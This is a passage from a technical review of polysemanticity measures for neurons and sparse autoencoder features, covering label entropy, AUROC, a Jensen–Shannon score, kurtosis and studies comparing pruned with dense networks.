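A measure that agreed perfectly with people about 20 images would still be untested on the neuron's other activations. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) describes a neuron in the language model GPT-2 small that has a common behaviour and a rare one. Among the texts that strongly activate it, examples of the common behaviour outnumber the rest by almost 50 to 1. Someone who looked at 20 of these texts at random would see only the common behaviour about two-thirds of the time. The rare behaviour would also barely raise label entropy. If the two behaviours corresponded to two classes, with shares of 98% and 2%, the entropy would be 0.10 nats, or 1.1 effective classes.

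Foote collects up to 100 texts that activate a neuron to at least 75% of its maximum and clusters them automatically. For each text, Foote keeps the products of the neuron's inputs and weights as a vector instead of adding them up. The vector shows which inputs were responsible for the activation. Two texts are similar if the same inputs activated the neuron in both, so the method doesn't need a second network to compare them. Foote uses the number of clusters and the distances between them as measures of polysemanticity.

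In an image network, the method could put mops and Komondors into one cluster, because it groups images by what the neuron receives and not by what they mean. The evidence for the method is still fairly limited. Compared with clustering the inputs without the weights, it reduced the median distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between them from 0.63 to 0.73. This shows that the clusters are tighter and further apart, but not that each one corresponds to a concept.

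### What averages lose

Label entropy uses only a neuron's total activation for each class. Suppose a neuron in a language model has an activation that averages about 10 on business news and about 14 on science news, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If the neuron does not activate on other topics and the two are equally common, they account for 42% and 58% of its total activation. The effective number of classes is 1.97, close to the value of 2 for a neuron that responds identically to both. But if the activations are normally distributed, a random science article has a higher activation than a random business article 99.8% of the time.

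AUROC detects this difference but can miss others. Suppose the activation is always 10 on business news, and on science news it is 0 half the time and 20 otherwise. Anyone who knew the activation could then name the topic, but the averages are equal, so label entropy can't distinguish the topics. The science article has the higher activation in exactly half of all pairs, so an AUROC that compares the two topics is 0.5, which is chance level.

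Haider and colleagues found that cases like the first one occur in language models. For a given neuron and topic, the activations usually form a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and different topics can have different centres. They define a neuron's range for a topic as

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its activations on that topic. In a normal distribution, this range contains almost 99% of the values.

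To test whether the ranges matter, Haider and colleagues set a neuron's activation to zero only when it fell within the target category's range. If all categories had the same range, this would harm the other categories as much as removing the neurons. In GPT-2, they applied both methods to half of the neurons in a layer, using DBpedia, a dataset of articles in 14 categories. Removing the neurons reduced accuracy by 81 points for the target category and 15 points for the others. Zeroing only the ranges reduced it by 78 and 1.5 points. In Llama, they applied both methods to 30% of the neurons. Removing the neurons reduced accuracy by 99 points for the target category and 91 points for the others. Zeroing only the ranges reduced it by 99 and 66 points, so most of the harm to the other categories remained.

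Results in an appendix to the paper suggest why the models differ. In BERT, another language model, 86% of the pairs of DBpedia categories overlapped by less than a quarter. In Llama, only 4% of the pairs of emotions overlapped so little, and 42% overlapped by more than three-quarters. Some of these pairs may come from less responsive neurons, where Haider and colleagues found more overlap. But they had also trained BERT and GPT-2 further to recognise these categories, and had not trained Llama this way. Separate ranges may therefore result largely from training a model to classify.

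Separate ranges also don't show that a neuron represents several concepts. One neuron in Llama had medium activations on typical technology news. Technology articles with unusually low activations tended to touch on sports or world affairs, and those with unusually high activations on business. Haider and colleagues used a language model that had been given the labels and the position of each example to help interpret this as different concepts in different ranges. But a neuron that responded to a single property, such as how commercial a text is, could produce much the same pattern.

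### A score for whole distributions

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, propose a score that uses a neuron's full distribution of activations for each class. For k classes, it is

D = √(J / log₂ k)

J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the pooled activations from all classes, with each class weighted equally, minus the average entropy within a class. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if none of them overlap. In the example where business news always gives 10 and science news gives 0 or 20, D is 1, although neither label entropy nor AUROC distinguishes the topics.

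They used the score to compare the neurons of Gemma, a language model, with two SAEs trained on its activations. The table shows the averages, with the number of SAE entries in the last two columns.

| Labels | Neurons | SAE, 16,000 entries | SAE, 65,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (4) | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| Types of name (7) | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
| News topics (4) | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
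| Emotions (6) | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| DBpedia categories (14) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |

The SAEs score higher on every dataset, and Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that the SAE entries are more monosemantic. On this view, a neuron that responds to several concepts can count as monosemantic if its activations for them differ enough. *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, which shares three authors with their paper, calls such a neuron polysemantic. The second usage fits the ordinary definition better, because a neuron with an activation of 10 on cats and 20 on trucks responds to two unrelated things, even though its activation always distinguishes them.

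J is the mutual information between the class and the activation when all classes are equally common. It therefore has the same problem as Morcos and colleagues' measure, which is that it favours neurons that respond to many classes. A neuron with an activation of 8 on one of the 14 DBpedia categories and 0.1 on the other 13 is an excellent detector for that one category, but its score is only 0.31, below the average for Gemma's ordinary neurons. A neuron with a different activation for each of the 14 categories would get a perfect score of 1.

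Fereidouni and colleagues add a rule that a neuron scores 1 if all its nonzero activations belong to one class. If the detector's activation on the other 13 categories were exactly 0 instead of 0.1, its score would rise from 0.31 to 1. SAE entries are exactly zero on most inputs, while ordinary language-model neurons rarely are, so some of the SAEs' advantage could come from this rule.

A simpler measure supports the same conclusion, though. For each of four parts of speech, Fereidouni and colleagues took the 80 neurons or SAE entries with the highest average activation. About 38% of the neurons were shared by all four, compared with about 18% of the entries in the smaller SAE. A weakness of using averages is that a neuron with high activation on every input would be in the top 80 for every part of speech.

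Interventions give more independent support. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to make the models lose one class while keeping the others. One of their methods weakens each activation according to how likely it is to come from the target class. It was more precise with SAE entries than with neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. A method that selects neurons by AUROC was more precise with SAE entries in all 40. Setting whole neurons or entries to zero was more precise with SAE entries in only 19 of 40. These results suggest that the SAEs separate the classes better than the neurons do, but they don't show that each entry responds to one concept.

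Labels for parts of speech and types of name are closer to concept labels than news topics are, because they apply to single words. But each word has only one label per dataset, so a neuron that responded to words about money would appear to mix nouns, verbs and adjectives.

### Kurtosis and a language model as judge

Dravid and colleagues used two more proxies to compare neurons that recur across independently trained models with those that don't. The one for language models requires neither labels nor activations. It compares a neuron's output weights with the vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives a similarity s for every token. Roughly speaking, a high s means that the neuron makes the model more likely to produce that token. The measure is the excess kurtosis of these similarities:

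κ = E[((s − μ)/σ)⁴] − 3

where μ and σ are their mean and standard deviation, and E is the average over all tokens. The value is 0 for a normal distribution and high if a few tokens have extreme similarities. For instance, if 10 out of 50,000 tokens have the same high similarity and the rest have none, κ is about 5,000. With 100 such tokens, it is about 500.

As models grew, average kurtosis rose for the recurring neurons and stayed near zero for the others. This suggests recurring neurons affect fewer tokens, but kurtosis doesn't depend on which tokens they are. A neuron that promotes ten animal names has the same kurtosis as one that promotes ten unrelated words with the same similarities. Kurtosis also describes only a neuron's output, and a neuron that promotes a single word could still respond to several unrelated things.

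For image models, Dravid and colleagues showed the vision-language judge, GPT-5.4, each neuron's 20 most activating images. At each model size, it judged five groups of 100 recurring neurons and five groups of 100 others. The share judged monosemantic rose with model size for the recurring neurons and fell for the others. The similar gap across two such different proxies is encouraging, but neither result compares a proxy with concept labels. They describe both measures as proxies and advise reading the results as relative trends.

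Dravid and colleagues checked two individual neurons against class labels. Both activated on JavaScript code in a large collection of text, but only one recurred across models. They used each neuron to pick out JavaScript functions from a labelled collection of code in several programming languages. They scored each selection with F1, which is 1 if the selection contains all the JavaScript functions and nothing else. The recurring neuron scored 0.98 and the other 0.09, while a random selection scored 0.06.

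The second neuron seemed to respond to JavaScript but was almost useless for identifying it. It turned out to respond to web-programming syntax more broadly, which a few examples of JavaScript wouldn't reveal. The first neuron is clearly selective among programming languages, but the test contained only code, so it doesn't show whether that neuron also responds to something unrelated in ordinary prose.

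### Which measures have passed which checks

The table gives the results for each measure, with a dash where these studies offer no relevant test.

| Measure | Null | Class labels | Concept labels or human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemanticity Index | Passed, but one of the three nulls is doubtful | Part of the score itself | – |
| SemanticLens polysemanticity score | – | – | Agreed with people about the strongest activations |
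| Jensen–Shannon score | – | Part of the score itself, with some support from interventions | – |
| Kurtosis of output weights | – | – | – |
| AUROC | – | Useful for choosing what to weaken in interventions | – |
| Label entropy | – | – | – |
| Class variance | – | – | – |

Only the SemanticLens score has passed a test of whether it measures the number of themes in a neuron's responses, and that test covered only the strongest responses. The result doesn't validate the measures in Zhang's comparison of dense and pruned networks. AUROC, label entropy and class variance are based on class labels rather than what the images look like, and the reverse is true of the SemanticLens score. The two approaches could easily rank the same neurons differently, and probably would for a neuron that detects wheels on six kinds of vehicle.

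## Do pruned networks score differently from dense ones?

In Zhang's study, neurons in pruned networks score differently from neurons in the original dense network, but most of the difference in discriminability comes from the training that follows pruning rather than the pruning itself. Zhang could not separate the two effects in the paper's first version, from March 2026, and added a dense network with the same extra training in the revision. Compared with this control, 70% sparsity has a small effect on discriminability, and the direction of the effect differs between the two models tested.

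### The first comparison

For the first version, Zhang used Wanda to prune DeiT-III to 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% sparsity, then finetuned each pruned network for two epochs. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Zhang picked the 50 most important neurons in an early block, a middle block and the last of the network's 12 blocks, and computed their AUROC, label entropy and class variance.

A fourth score, ablation impact, measures how much the network's output for a class depends on its 50 neurons. Zhang fixed all 50 at their mean activations and calculated

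impact = (z_c − z_c′) / ‖z‖

where z_c is the network's score for the class, z_c′ is that score after the intervention, and ‖z‖ is the length of the vector of all class scores. If pruning concentrated the computation in fewer neurons, the impact should rise.

AUROC, label entropy and class variance showed no consistent change with sparsity. At 70% sparsity, a few classes had an unusually high ablation impact in the early and middle blocks, but most did not. Zhang concluded that neurons in pruned networks remain about as polysemantic as those in dense ones.

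This conclusion is stronger than the scores justify, because stable scores are evidence of stable polysemanticity only if they track polysemanticity, which the study didn't test. Zhang listed the lack of concept annotations as a limitation and suggested concept probes as a possible next step. Another limitation is that networks trained to be sparse from the start, such as the language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025), might behave differently.

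Zhang also found that the parts of the network needed to recognise a class had about 2.5 times fewer connections at 70% sparsity, but did not include a smaller share of the network's neurons and other components. Zhang found no consistent improvement in the accuracy of maps showing which pixels influenced a decision.

The accuracies in the first version were already a sign that something besides pruning was changing the networks. The dense network classified 83.7% of images correctly, and the networks at 10%, 30% and 50% sparsity got 81.5%, 81.7% and 81.6%. Removing the least important tenth of the weights seemed to lower accuracy by about two percentage points, while removing another 40% didn't lower it further. This would be an odd effect of pruning. A simpler explanation is that finetuning lowered the accuracy, since only the pruned networks had been finetuned.

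*Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) reports that most papers comparing pruning methods start from the same base network but don't also use the same number of finetuning epochs or the same learning-rate schedule. A difference between two pruned networks may therefore come from how they were finetuned.

### A dense network with the same finetuning

In the revision, Zhang finetuned a copy of the dense network without pruning it. Its accuracy was 81.6%, almost the same as the accuracy of the networks at 10% to 50% sparsity. The table shows results for the selected neurons in the last block. Its pruned networks are the ones Zhang pruned with Wanda and finetuned on the class labels.

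| Network | Accuracy | Discriminability | Label entropy (nats) | Effective classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 83.7% | 0.853 | 3.23 | 25 |
| Finetuned dense | 81.6% | 0.773 | 3.40 | 30 |
| 70% pruned | 80.4% | 0.791 | 3.39 | 30 |
| 90% pruned | 61.5% | 0.774 | 3.80 | 45 |

Finetuning a dense network without pruning it lowers discriminability from 0.853 to 0.773. A network with 70% of its weights pruned and the same training scores 0.791, which is 0.018 higher than this control, so the drop from 0.853 can't be attributed to pruning. Finetuning also accounts for the whole increase in label entropy at 70% sparsity, where the effective number of classes rises from 25 to 30.

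Other results also suggest that finetuning changed the network considerably. On 2,000 test images, the dense network gave its predicted class an average probability of 0.775. After finetuning, this rose to 0.889, although accuracy had fallen. The 70% pruned network averaged 0.857 after finetuning on labels, but only 0.748 after distillation, so the higher confidence seems to come from training on labels.

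Distilling a dense network from itself would not change it, because it already reproduces its own outputs perfectly. Zhang therefore compares distilled networks directly with the original dense one.

Finetuning also affected some classes more than others. For each class, Zhang calculated how much accuracy changed when the dense network was finetuned, and how much it differed between the finetuned control and the 70% pruned network. The standard deviation of these differences across classes was 5.3 percentage points for finetuning and 5.7 for pruning. With 50 test images per class, some of this variation is noise. When Zhang split each class's images in half, the changes in the two halves had a correlation of 0.54 for finetuning and 0.49 for pruning. Still, finetuning seems to shift accuracy between classes about as much as pruning does.

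*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) finds that finetuning changes the directions that CLIP's image network uses to represent images, as well as the strength of existing features. Averaging the weights from before and after finetuning partly reverses the change in directions. The study doesn't involve pruning, but it supports the case for a finetuned control.

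### How large are the effects?

With 1,000 classes, even tiny differences would pass an ordinary significance test. Zhang therefore relies on an effect size called d_z. For each class, one takes the average score of the selected neurons in both networks and subtracts one from the other. Then

d_z = (mean of the differences) / (standard deviation of the differences)

The value is far from 0 if the scores of most classes change in the same direction by similar amounts, and close to 0 if increases and decreases cancel out.

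The statistic in a paired t-test is t = d_z × √n, where n is the number of pairs. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* points out that t tends to grow with sample size, while d_z does not. With 1,000 classes, a d_z of only 0.062 gives a t of 1.96, the usual threshold for significance.

Finetuning changes discriminability by −0.080 on average (d_z = −3.01), and pruning to 70% changes it by +0.018 (d_z = +0.65). The standard deviation of the differences is therefore about 0.027 in both cases. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, finetuning lowered the average in almost every class, while pruning raised it in about three-quarters of them.

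Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns against rigid use of the common benchmarks for this type of effect size, 0.2 (small), 0.5 (medium) and 0.8 (large). They are arbitrary, and d_z also depends on how closely the paired scores are correlated. Suppose the class scores in each of two networks have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the average difference is 0.02. If the correlation between the networks is 0.5, d_z is 0.4, but if it is 0.9, d_z is 0.89 because the differences vary less.

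Averaging 50 neurons per class also makes the differences less variable. A d_z of −3.01 means almost every class average fell, but it doesn't show that almost every neuron became less discriminative. Lakens recommends interpreting effect sizes by comparing them with other effects. Finetuning is the obvious comparison for pruning because the measure, the classes and the original network are the same. The effect of finetuning was more than four times as large as that of pruning, and in the opposite direction.

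Pruning had the opposite effect in DeiT-B, an earlier vision transformer from the same family. Pruning to 70% made its selected neurons less discriminative than those of the finetuned control (d_z = −0.55). Zhang scored DeiT-B on 100 classes, which gives t = −5.5, and DeiT-III on 1,000 classes, which gives t ≈ 20.6. Both results are highly significant.

### Neurons that suppress a class

Many of the selected neurons suppress the class and have an AUROC below 0.5. The first version of the paper averaged these values with those of neurons that promote the class. The revision uses discriminability instead, which changes the result.

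| Last block | Average AUROC | Average discriminability |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.351 | 0.853 |
| Finetuned dense | 0.458 | 0.773 |
| 70% pruned | 0.406 | 0.791 |

The 70% pruned network has a higher average AUROC than the original dense network but lower discriminability, which means its neurons separate the classes less well on average. A higher average AUROC therefore does not necessarily mean that neurons are more selective.

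Assuming that the two averages cover the same neurons and classes, we can also combine them to see whether promoting or suppressing neurons changed. A neuron's distance from 0.5 is the same in both measures, but for a suppressing neuron it counts as negative in AUROC. In the dense network, the distances average 0.353 without signs and −0.149 with them. Promoting neurons therefore contribute (0.353 − 0.149)/2 ≈ 0.10 to the average unsigned distance, and suppressing neurons contribute (0.353 + 0.149)/2 ≈ 0.25.

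In the finetuned control, promoting neurons contribute about 0.12 and suppressing neurons about 0.16. The whole fall in discriminability therefore comes from suppressing neurons. Either fewer of them were among the top 50, or they separated the classes less well. In the 70% pruned network, the contributions are about 0.10 and 0.19. The average increase of 0.018 over the control combines a larger contribution from suppressing neurons with a smaller one from promoting neurons.

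We can't infer much about polysemanticity from either change. A neuron that responds weakly to zebras must respond more strongly to some other images. Those images might all show indoor scenes, or they might have nothing in common, and the neuron's discriminability for zebras could be the same in both cases.

### Where the measures disagree

At 90% sparsity, discriminability is almost the same as in the finetuned control (0.774 compared with 0.773). But label entropy rises from 3.40 to 3.80 nats, which corresponds to an increase in the effective number of classes from 30 to 45.

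Surprisingly, discriminability doesn't fall even though the network's accuracy falls by 20 percentage points. This may be because AUROC compares a class with all 999 others, most of which look nothing like it. A neuron can separate huskies from almost everything else in ImageNet without separating them from malamutes. If heavy pruning mainly destroys such fine distinctions, accuracy will fall much more than discriminability.

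Some of the rise in entropy could come from higher background activation. Recomputing the entropy after subtracting each neuron's typical activation would show how much.

The effective number of classes also needs some caution, because it assumes that every class has the same number of images. The revision's appendices suggest that Zhang computed label entropy on sets in which half the images belong to the target class. On such a set, a neuron that responds equally to every image gets half of its total activation from one class. If the other images are spread evenly over the 999 remaining classes, its entropy is

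H = ln 2 + ½ ln 999 ≈ 4.15

This corresponds to about 63 effective classes, even though the neuron has no preference. A value of 45 would then be fairly close to an unselective neuron's, and the dense network's 25 wouldn't mean that its neurons are nearly silent on most classes. The networks can still be compared with one another, but the values shouldn't be read as the number of classes a neuron responds to.

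On this kind of set, entropy would also partly depend on whether a neuron promotes or suppresses the target class. A promoting neuron gets more of its total from the target class, which lowers its entropy. A neuron that is silent on the target class gets all of its total from the other images, so its entropy can be as high as ln 999 ≈ 6.9. A change in the proportions of these two kinds of neuron could therefore change the average entropy even if no neuron responded to more concepts.

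The measures also give conflicting results in the early and middle blocks, where finetuning lowered discriminability, though less than in the last block, but left label entropy nearly unchanged. The effect of pruning was positive or negative depending on the block and the pruning method. If pruning had a general effect on neurons, we would expect a more consistent pattern.

Class variance can also contradict the other measures. In the first version, Zhang applied the same scores to sparse autoencoder features. At 10% sparsity, both AUROC and class variance were higher than for the dense network. The higher AUROC indicates that the features became more selective, but the higher class variance indicates that their responses within a class became less consistent. The two results may well be compatible, since a feature that detects part of an object can be highly specific to a class but inactive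 on many of its images.

### What happens to SAE features

For the SAE comparison, Zhang trained a separate SAE for each network on the CLS activations after the last block. Each SAE had 24,576 entries and kept an average of 128 active per image. The table shows the share of the activations' variance that each SAE explains, which is a common measure of SAE quality, and how many of its entries were dead, meaning never active on the images examined.

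| Network | Variance explained | Dead entries |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 99.25% | 85.9% |
| Finetuned dense | 96.14% | 75.5% |
| 10% pruned | 95.96% | 75.0% |
| 50% pruned | 95.39% | 73.0% |
| 70% pruned | 94.06% | 68.3% |

The first version included all these rows except the finetuned control. Zhang took the results as a sign that pruned networks spread information over more features, but the control shows that finetuning accounts for much of the change. Entries in use rise from about 3,500 in the dense network to 6,000 after finetuning, and to 7,800 at 70% sparsity. Unexplained variance rises from 0.75% to 3.86% and then to 5.94%.

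AUROC was higher at 10% sparsity than in the dense network, and the first version also suggested that light pruning might make some features more selective. But the 10% pruned network had also been finetuned, and its SAE scores are almost identical to the control's in both columns. The revision reports that features have lower discriminability in the finetuned and pruned networks than in the dense network. As with neurons, AUROC and discriminability may move in opposite directions because some features are less active on the target class.

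SAE training starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same network can learn different features. To check whether this affected the scores, Zhang trained a second SAE on the dense network. Average discriminability was 0.687 with both SAEs, so random variation between SAEs probably doesn't explain the lower values in the other networks.

The lower discriminability after pruning could mean that the network's features are less specific, or that the SAE fits the pruned network worse and is worse at finding them. Zhang chose the SAE settings on the dense network and used them for all the others. In the 70% pruned network, allowing 256 active entries instead of 128 reduced the error from 5.7% to 3.2%.

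Another approach is to keep one SAE fixed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies an SAE trained on the original language model to its finetuned versions, so any change in the SAE's output must come from the model. However, the fixed SAE may miss features that appear only after finetuning, and it may describe the changed activations poorly. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) investigates when an SAE trained on a dense language model remains valid after pruning. Using both a fixed SAE and newly trained ones would be more informative than using either alone.

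If neuron and SAE scores measured the same property, they should at least improve and worsen for the same classes. Zhang tested this by calculating how each score changed between the finetuned control and the 70% pruned network, then correlating the changes across 100 classes.

| Neuron score | SAE score | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminability | Discriminability | +0.21 | +0.01 to +0.40 |
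| Label entropy | Label entropy | +0.01 | −0.18 to +0.21 |
| Discriminability | Label entropy | −0.13 | −0.33 to +0.07 |
| Label entropy | Discriminability | +0.03 | −0.17 to +0.24 |

Even the same measure agrees only weakly, or not at all, between neurons and SAE features. Some of this disagreement could be noise, because the changes at 70% sparsity are small. The neurons are also in the MLP block, whereas the SAE is applied to the sum of everything the network has added to the CLS token up to that point. Still, a result for SAE features can't replace a result for neurons.

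### Choosing the neurons

Zhang chooses the top 50 neurons separately in each network, so their average discriminability can change even if no individual neuron does. Suppose a layer has four neurons with discriminabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, and we average the two most important. In the dense network, these are the two with 0.9. Pruning removes some of the later connections that use one of them, and a neuron with 0.7 replaces it in the top two. The average falls from 0.9 to 0.8, although every neuron responds as before.

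This is especially likely to matter because the selection depends partly on the property being measured. Neurons with unusual activations on a class get higher importance estimates and also tend to have high discriminability.

Using the dense network's top 50 neurons in every network would create a different bias. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a similar error in neuroscience, in which researchers group neurons by their activity before an intervention and then find that the least active ones have become more active. This can happen even if the intervention does nothing, because some neurons were in the low group only by chance. Some of the dense network's top neurons would likewise be selected partly because of noise, so their scores would tend to fall in any other network. Choosing the top neurons separately for each network at least gives them all the same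 advantage.

It would be better to choose neurons on one set of images and score them on another. Finetuning and pruning keep each neuron's position in the layer, so one could also score each network's top neurons in the other network. If both sets of neurons changed in the same way, selection couldn't fully explain the change. It would also help to average the scores over all 3,072 neurons in the block.

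Zhang's sparse probes avoid some of these problems. They test whether pruning spreads information about a class over more neurons. For each of 100 classes, Zhang ranked the neurons in a block by their AUROC on half of the images. Zhang then trained a simple classifier to recognise the class from the few top-ranked neurons and tested it on the other half.

In the early blocks, the best single neuron reached an AUROC of 0.782 in the finetuned control and 0.766 in the 70% pruned network, and eight neurons reached 0.884 and 0.880. Results in the late blocks did not change at 70% sparsity. At 90% sparsity, the early blocks lost some information, with AUROC falling to 0.702 for one neuron and 0.857 for eight. AUROC in the late blocks fell less, from 0.963 to 0.948.

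These results provide fairly good evidence that pruning up to 70% doesn't spread classes over many more neurons. They are only indirect evidence about polysemanticity, because they measure how many neurons it takes to recognise a class, not how many concepts each neuron responds to. The two are related, since if every class used twice as many neurons from the same set, the average neuron would serve twice as many classes. But a neuron could start responding to a second, unrelated concept without affecting how well the best eight neurons recognise a class.

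### Training runs and class labels

Zhang's intervals show how much the results would vary with a different choice of classes or images, but not how much they would vary if one pruned and finetuned the network again. Finetuning involves randomness, such as the order of the training images, so two runs with identical settings produce slightly different networks.

This could easily matter for an effect as small as +0.018. If the average discriminability varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two networks would have a standard deviation of about 0.014, and an increase of 0.018 would be unremarkable, however many classes it was averaged over. The fall of 0.080 after finetuning would still be far larger than expected by chance. Pruning had opposite effects in DeiT-III and DeiT-B, and repeated runs would also help show whether the two models really respond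 differently or whether one or both results are due to chance.

More runs wouldn't solve the problem with using class labels. The finetuned control and the 70% pruned network have almost the same label entropy, but their neurons may not respond to equally coherent sets of classes. The sets may have become more coherent for some neurons and less coherent for others.

Even the higher entropy at 90% sparsity doesn't necessarily mean that neurons are more polysemantic. ImageNet has more than 100 classes for dog breeds. Suppose a neuron in the dense network responds only to huskies, and heavy pruning destroys the connections that distinguish huskies from other dogs. The neuron might then respond to all dogs. Its label entropy would rise sharply and the network would confuse more breeds, but the neuron would still respond to a single concept.

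## Does checking against concepts change the comparison of dense and pruned networks?

So far, checks against concepts have not shown that pruning makes neurons more or less polysemantic. Frankle and Bau found that moderate pruning barely changes how many neurons match a labelled concept. Two studies with planted features found small or inconsistent changes in the number of features per neuron. Other studies of pruned image classifiers mostly measured something else. It is also unknown whether a statistic such as label entropy relates to concepts in the same way in pruned and dense networks.

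### The first test with labelled concepts

In 2019, Frankle and Bau applied Network Dissection to ResNet-50 before and after pruning. They removed the 20% of weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the remaining weights to their values from early in the original training, and trained the network again, repeating this cycle many times. Researchers call this the lottery ticket procedure, after the hypothesis that a dense network contains small subnetworks that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone. Because the network relearns almost everything, it can develop new features that suit its smaller size.

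Frankle and Bau examined 2,048 neurons in the last group of layers. They counted how many matched at least one concept with an IoU above 0.05, and how many distinct concepts had at least one matching neuron. In three networks with different random starting weights, both counts stayed roughly constant until only 16.8% of the weights remained, which takes eight rounds of pruning (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.168). After that, they gradually declined. Accuracy followed almost the same pattern, matching the original network's down to 16.8% of the weights and falling about one percentage point below it at 10%. Concepts for objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than simpler ones.

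According to the paper's abstract, there is no loss until more than 90% of the weights are removed, but in the results section the decline starts at about 83%.

These counts measure how many neurons match some concept, not how many concepts each neuron has. But the stable counts provide some indirect evidence about polysemanticity, because a neuron's mask has a fixed size and a second concept leaves less of it for the first.

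Suppose a neuron's mask has 100 pixels and shares 20 of them with a concept that covers 300. The IoU is 20/380 = 0.053, just above the cut-off. If half of the mask shifts to an unrelated concept, the shared pixels fall to about 10 and the IoU to 10/390 = 0.026, so the neuron no longer counts as a match. A neuron that shared 80 pixels with the concept would drop from 0.25 to 0.11 and still count. Mu and Andreas found an average best IoU of only 0.059 in a smaller ResNet, so many matches in ResNet-50 are probably close to the cut-off too. If pruning had given most neurons a strong second concept, the number of matching neurons should have fallen noticeably, unless new matches replaced the lost ones.

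This is evidence against a large, general increase in polysemanticity at moderate sparsity. It doesn't rule out a small increase, or second concepts that appear only in a neuron's weaker activations. It also provides little evidence about neurons that matched no concept to begin with, which may include the most polysemantic ones. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that in the original Network Dissection results, only a small fraction of the neurons in a ResNet had an IoU above 0.04 with any concept. Up to 37 neurons matched "airplane", so a network could lose 36 airplane detectors without reducing the number of distinct concepts.

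The total can also stay stable while individual neurons change. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the neurons that originally matched a concept still matched one, and about 70% of those matched the same concept as before. So about 56% of the original detectors (0.8 × 0.7) kept their concept. Some of these changes would probably happen without pruning, because retraining from an early point can lead to a different result. Separating the effects of pruning and retraining would require retraining the dense network from the same early point and counting how many of its neurons change concept.

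Frankle and Bau warn that other ways of training the pruned network might give different results. Ordinary finetuning gives a network much less opportunity to learn new features, so it might keep its original concepts better, or it might fail to find features suited to fewer weights. Zhang trained the pruned networks for only two epochs, starting from their dense weights, so the result for ResNet-50 may not apply to them.

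### Counting planted features after pruning

With planted features, researchers can count the features each neuron responds to instead of looking for a single match. Plettscher's bachelor's thesis, *Influence of Pruning on Polysemanticity in Artificial Neural Networks*, does this for networks that lose whole neurons rather than single weights. This tests the capacity argument more directly, because removing neurons reduces the number of dimensions that features can share.

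Plettscher uses a randomly generated network to define the features and the correct outputs. A second network, an encoder, compresses the features into fewer inputs, and a third network learns to predict the outputs from these inputs. Plettscher removes the neurons whose input weights have the smallest average magnitude, then retrains the pruned network for 50 epochs.

The number of features for a neuron with activation a is

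count = Σᵢ |∂a/∂fᵢ| / maxⱼ |∂a/∂fⱼ|

where each derivative measures how much the activation changes when the value of one feature changes slightly. A neuron with derivatives of 1, 1 and 0 has a count of 2, and one with derivatives of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 has a count of 1.6. Plettscher also considered the entropy of the derivatives, but rejected it because it can't distinguish a neuron with no features from a neuron with one.

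The formula needs no cut-off, but many weak responses can add up to a high count. A neuron with a derivative of 1 for one feature and 0.1 for 31 others has a count of 4.1, although one feature clearly dominates.

In networks with ReLU, the derivatives depend on the input. Plettscher therefore averages each derivative while raising one feature from 0 to 1 and keeping the others at 0. This can miss neurons that respond only to combinations of features. For example, the neuron ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) is active only when f₁ and f₂ add up to more than 1. Raising either feature alone to 1 never activates it, so its count is 0 even though it depends on both.

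Plettscher ran six experiments, each with and without dropout. The table shows how the average count at high pruning levels compares with the count before pruning.

| Experiment | Planted features | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear 1 | 32 | No significant change | Small decrease |
| Linear 2 | 64 | Increase of over 5%, with large fluctuations | Slight decrease |
| ReLU 1 | 16 | No significant change | No significant change |
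| ReLU 2 | 32 | Decrease of about 5% | Decrease of 11% |
| ReLU 3 | 64 | Tendency to decrease | No trend |
| ReLU 4 | 128 | Decrease | Decrease |

Plettscher expected pruning to raise the count, because fewer neurons would have to represent the same features. Plettscher concluded that the effect was not definitive, though the count tended to fall in some cases.

Even that tendency may be due to chance. In the second linear experiment, the average count fell by around 7% between networks with 16% and 18% of their parameters removed. Such a small difference in pruning is unlikely to change the count that much, so much of the fall was probably chance. Most of the changes in the table are no larger than this one.

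Training alone also changed the count. In the third ReLU experiment, as the original networks trained, it rose by about 6% without dropout and fell by about 19% with dropout. The thesis doesn't describe a network trained for another 50 epochs without pruning, so extra training could explain some of the decreases. A finetuned dense control would address this, as it did for Zhang.

Removing neurons can also change the average count without affecting the neurons that remain. If four neurons have counts of 4, 4, 2 and 2, the average is 3. Removing the first two lowers it to 2, although neither of the remaining neurons has become more specialised.

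The encoder may limit how much the count can change. In the first linear experiment, it compresses 32 features into ten inputs. If all the features are mixed in those inputs, a neuron in a linear network can usually be insensitive to at most nine of them, because it has only ten numbers to combine. It will respond at least slightly to the other 23, however many neurons the network has. The way Plettscher generated the data could therefore partly explain the missing trend.

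In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) remove single weights instead, which is closer to what Zhang does. Their small networks receive inputs that are either on or off and must detect whether all four inputs in any of several groups are on. Neurons that support the answer "yes" tend to develop positive weights for all four inputs in a group, while neurons that support "no" tend to develop one positive and three negative weights. Bebchuk and Shavit call these patterns codes and look for them after mathematically undoing a step that mixes the inputs.

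The reported code totals are for a whole layer, so the averages in the last column are those totals divided by the 32 neurons. Each pruned network has lost half of the layer's weights.

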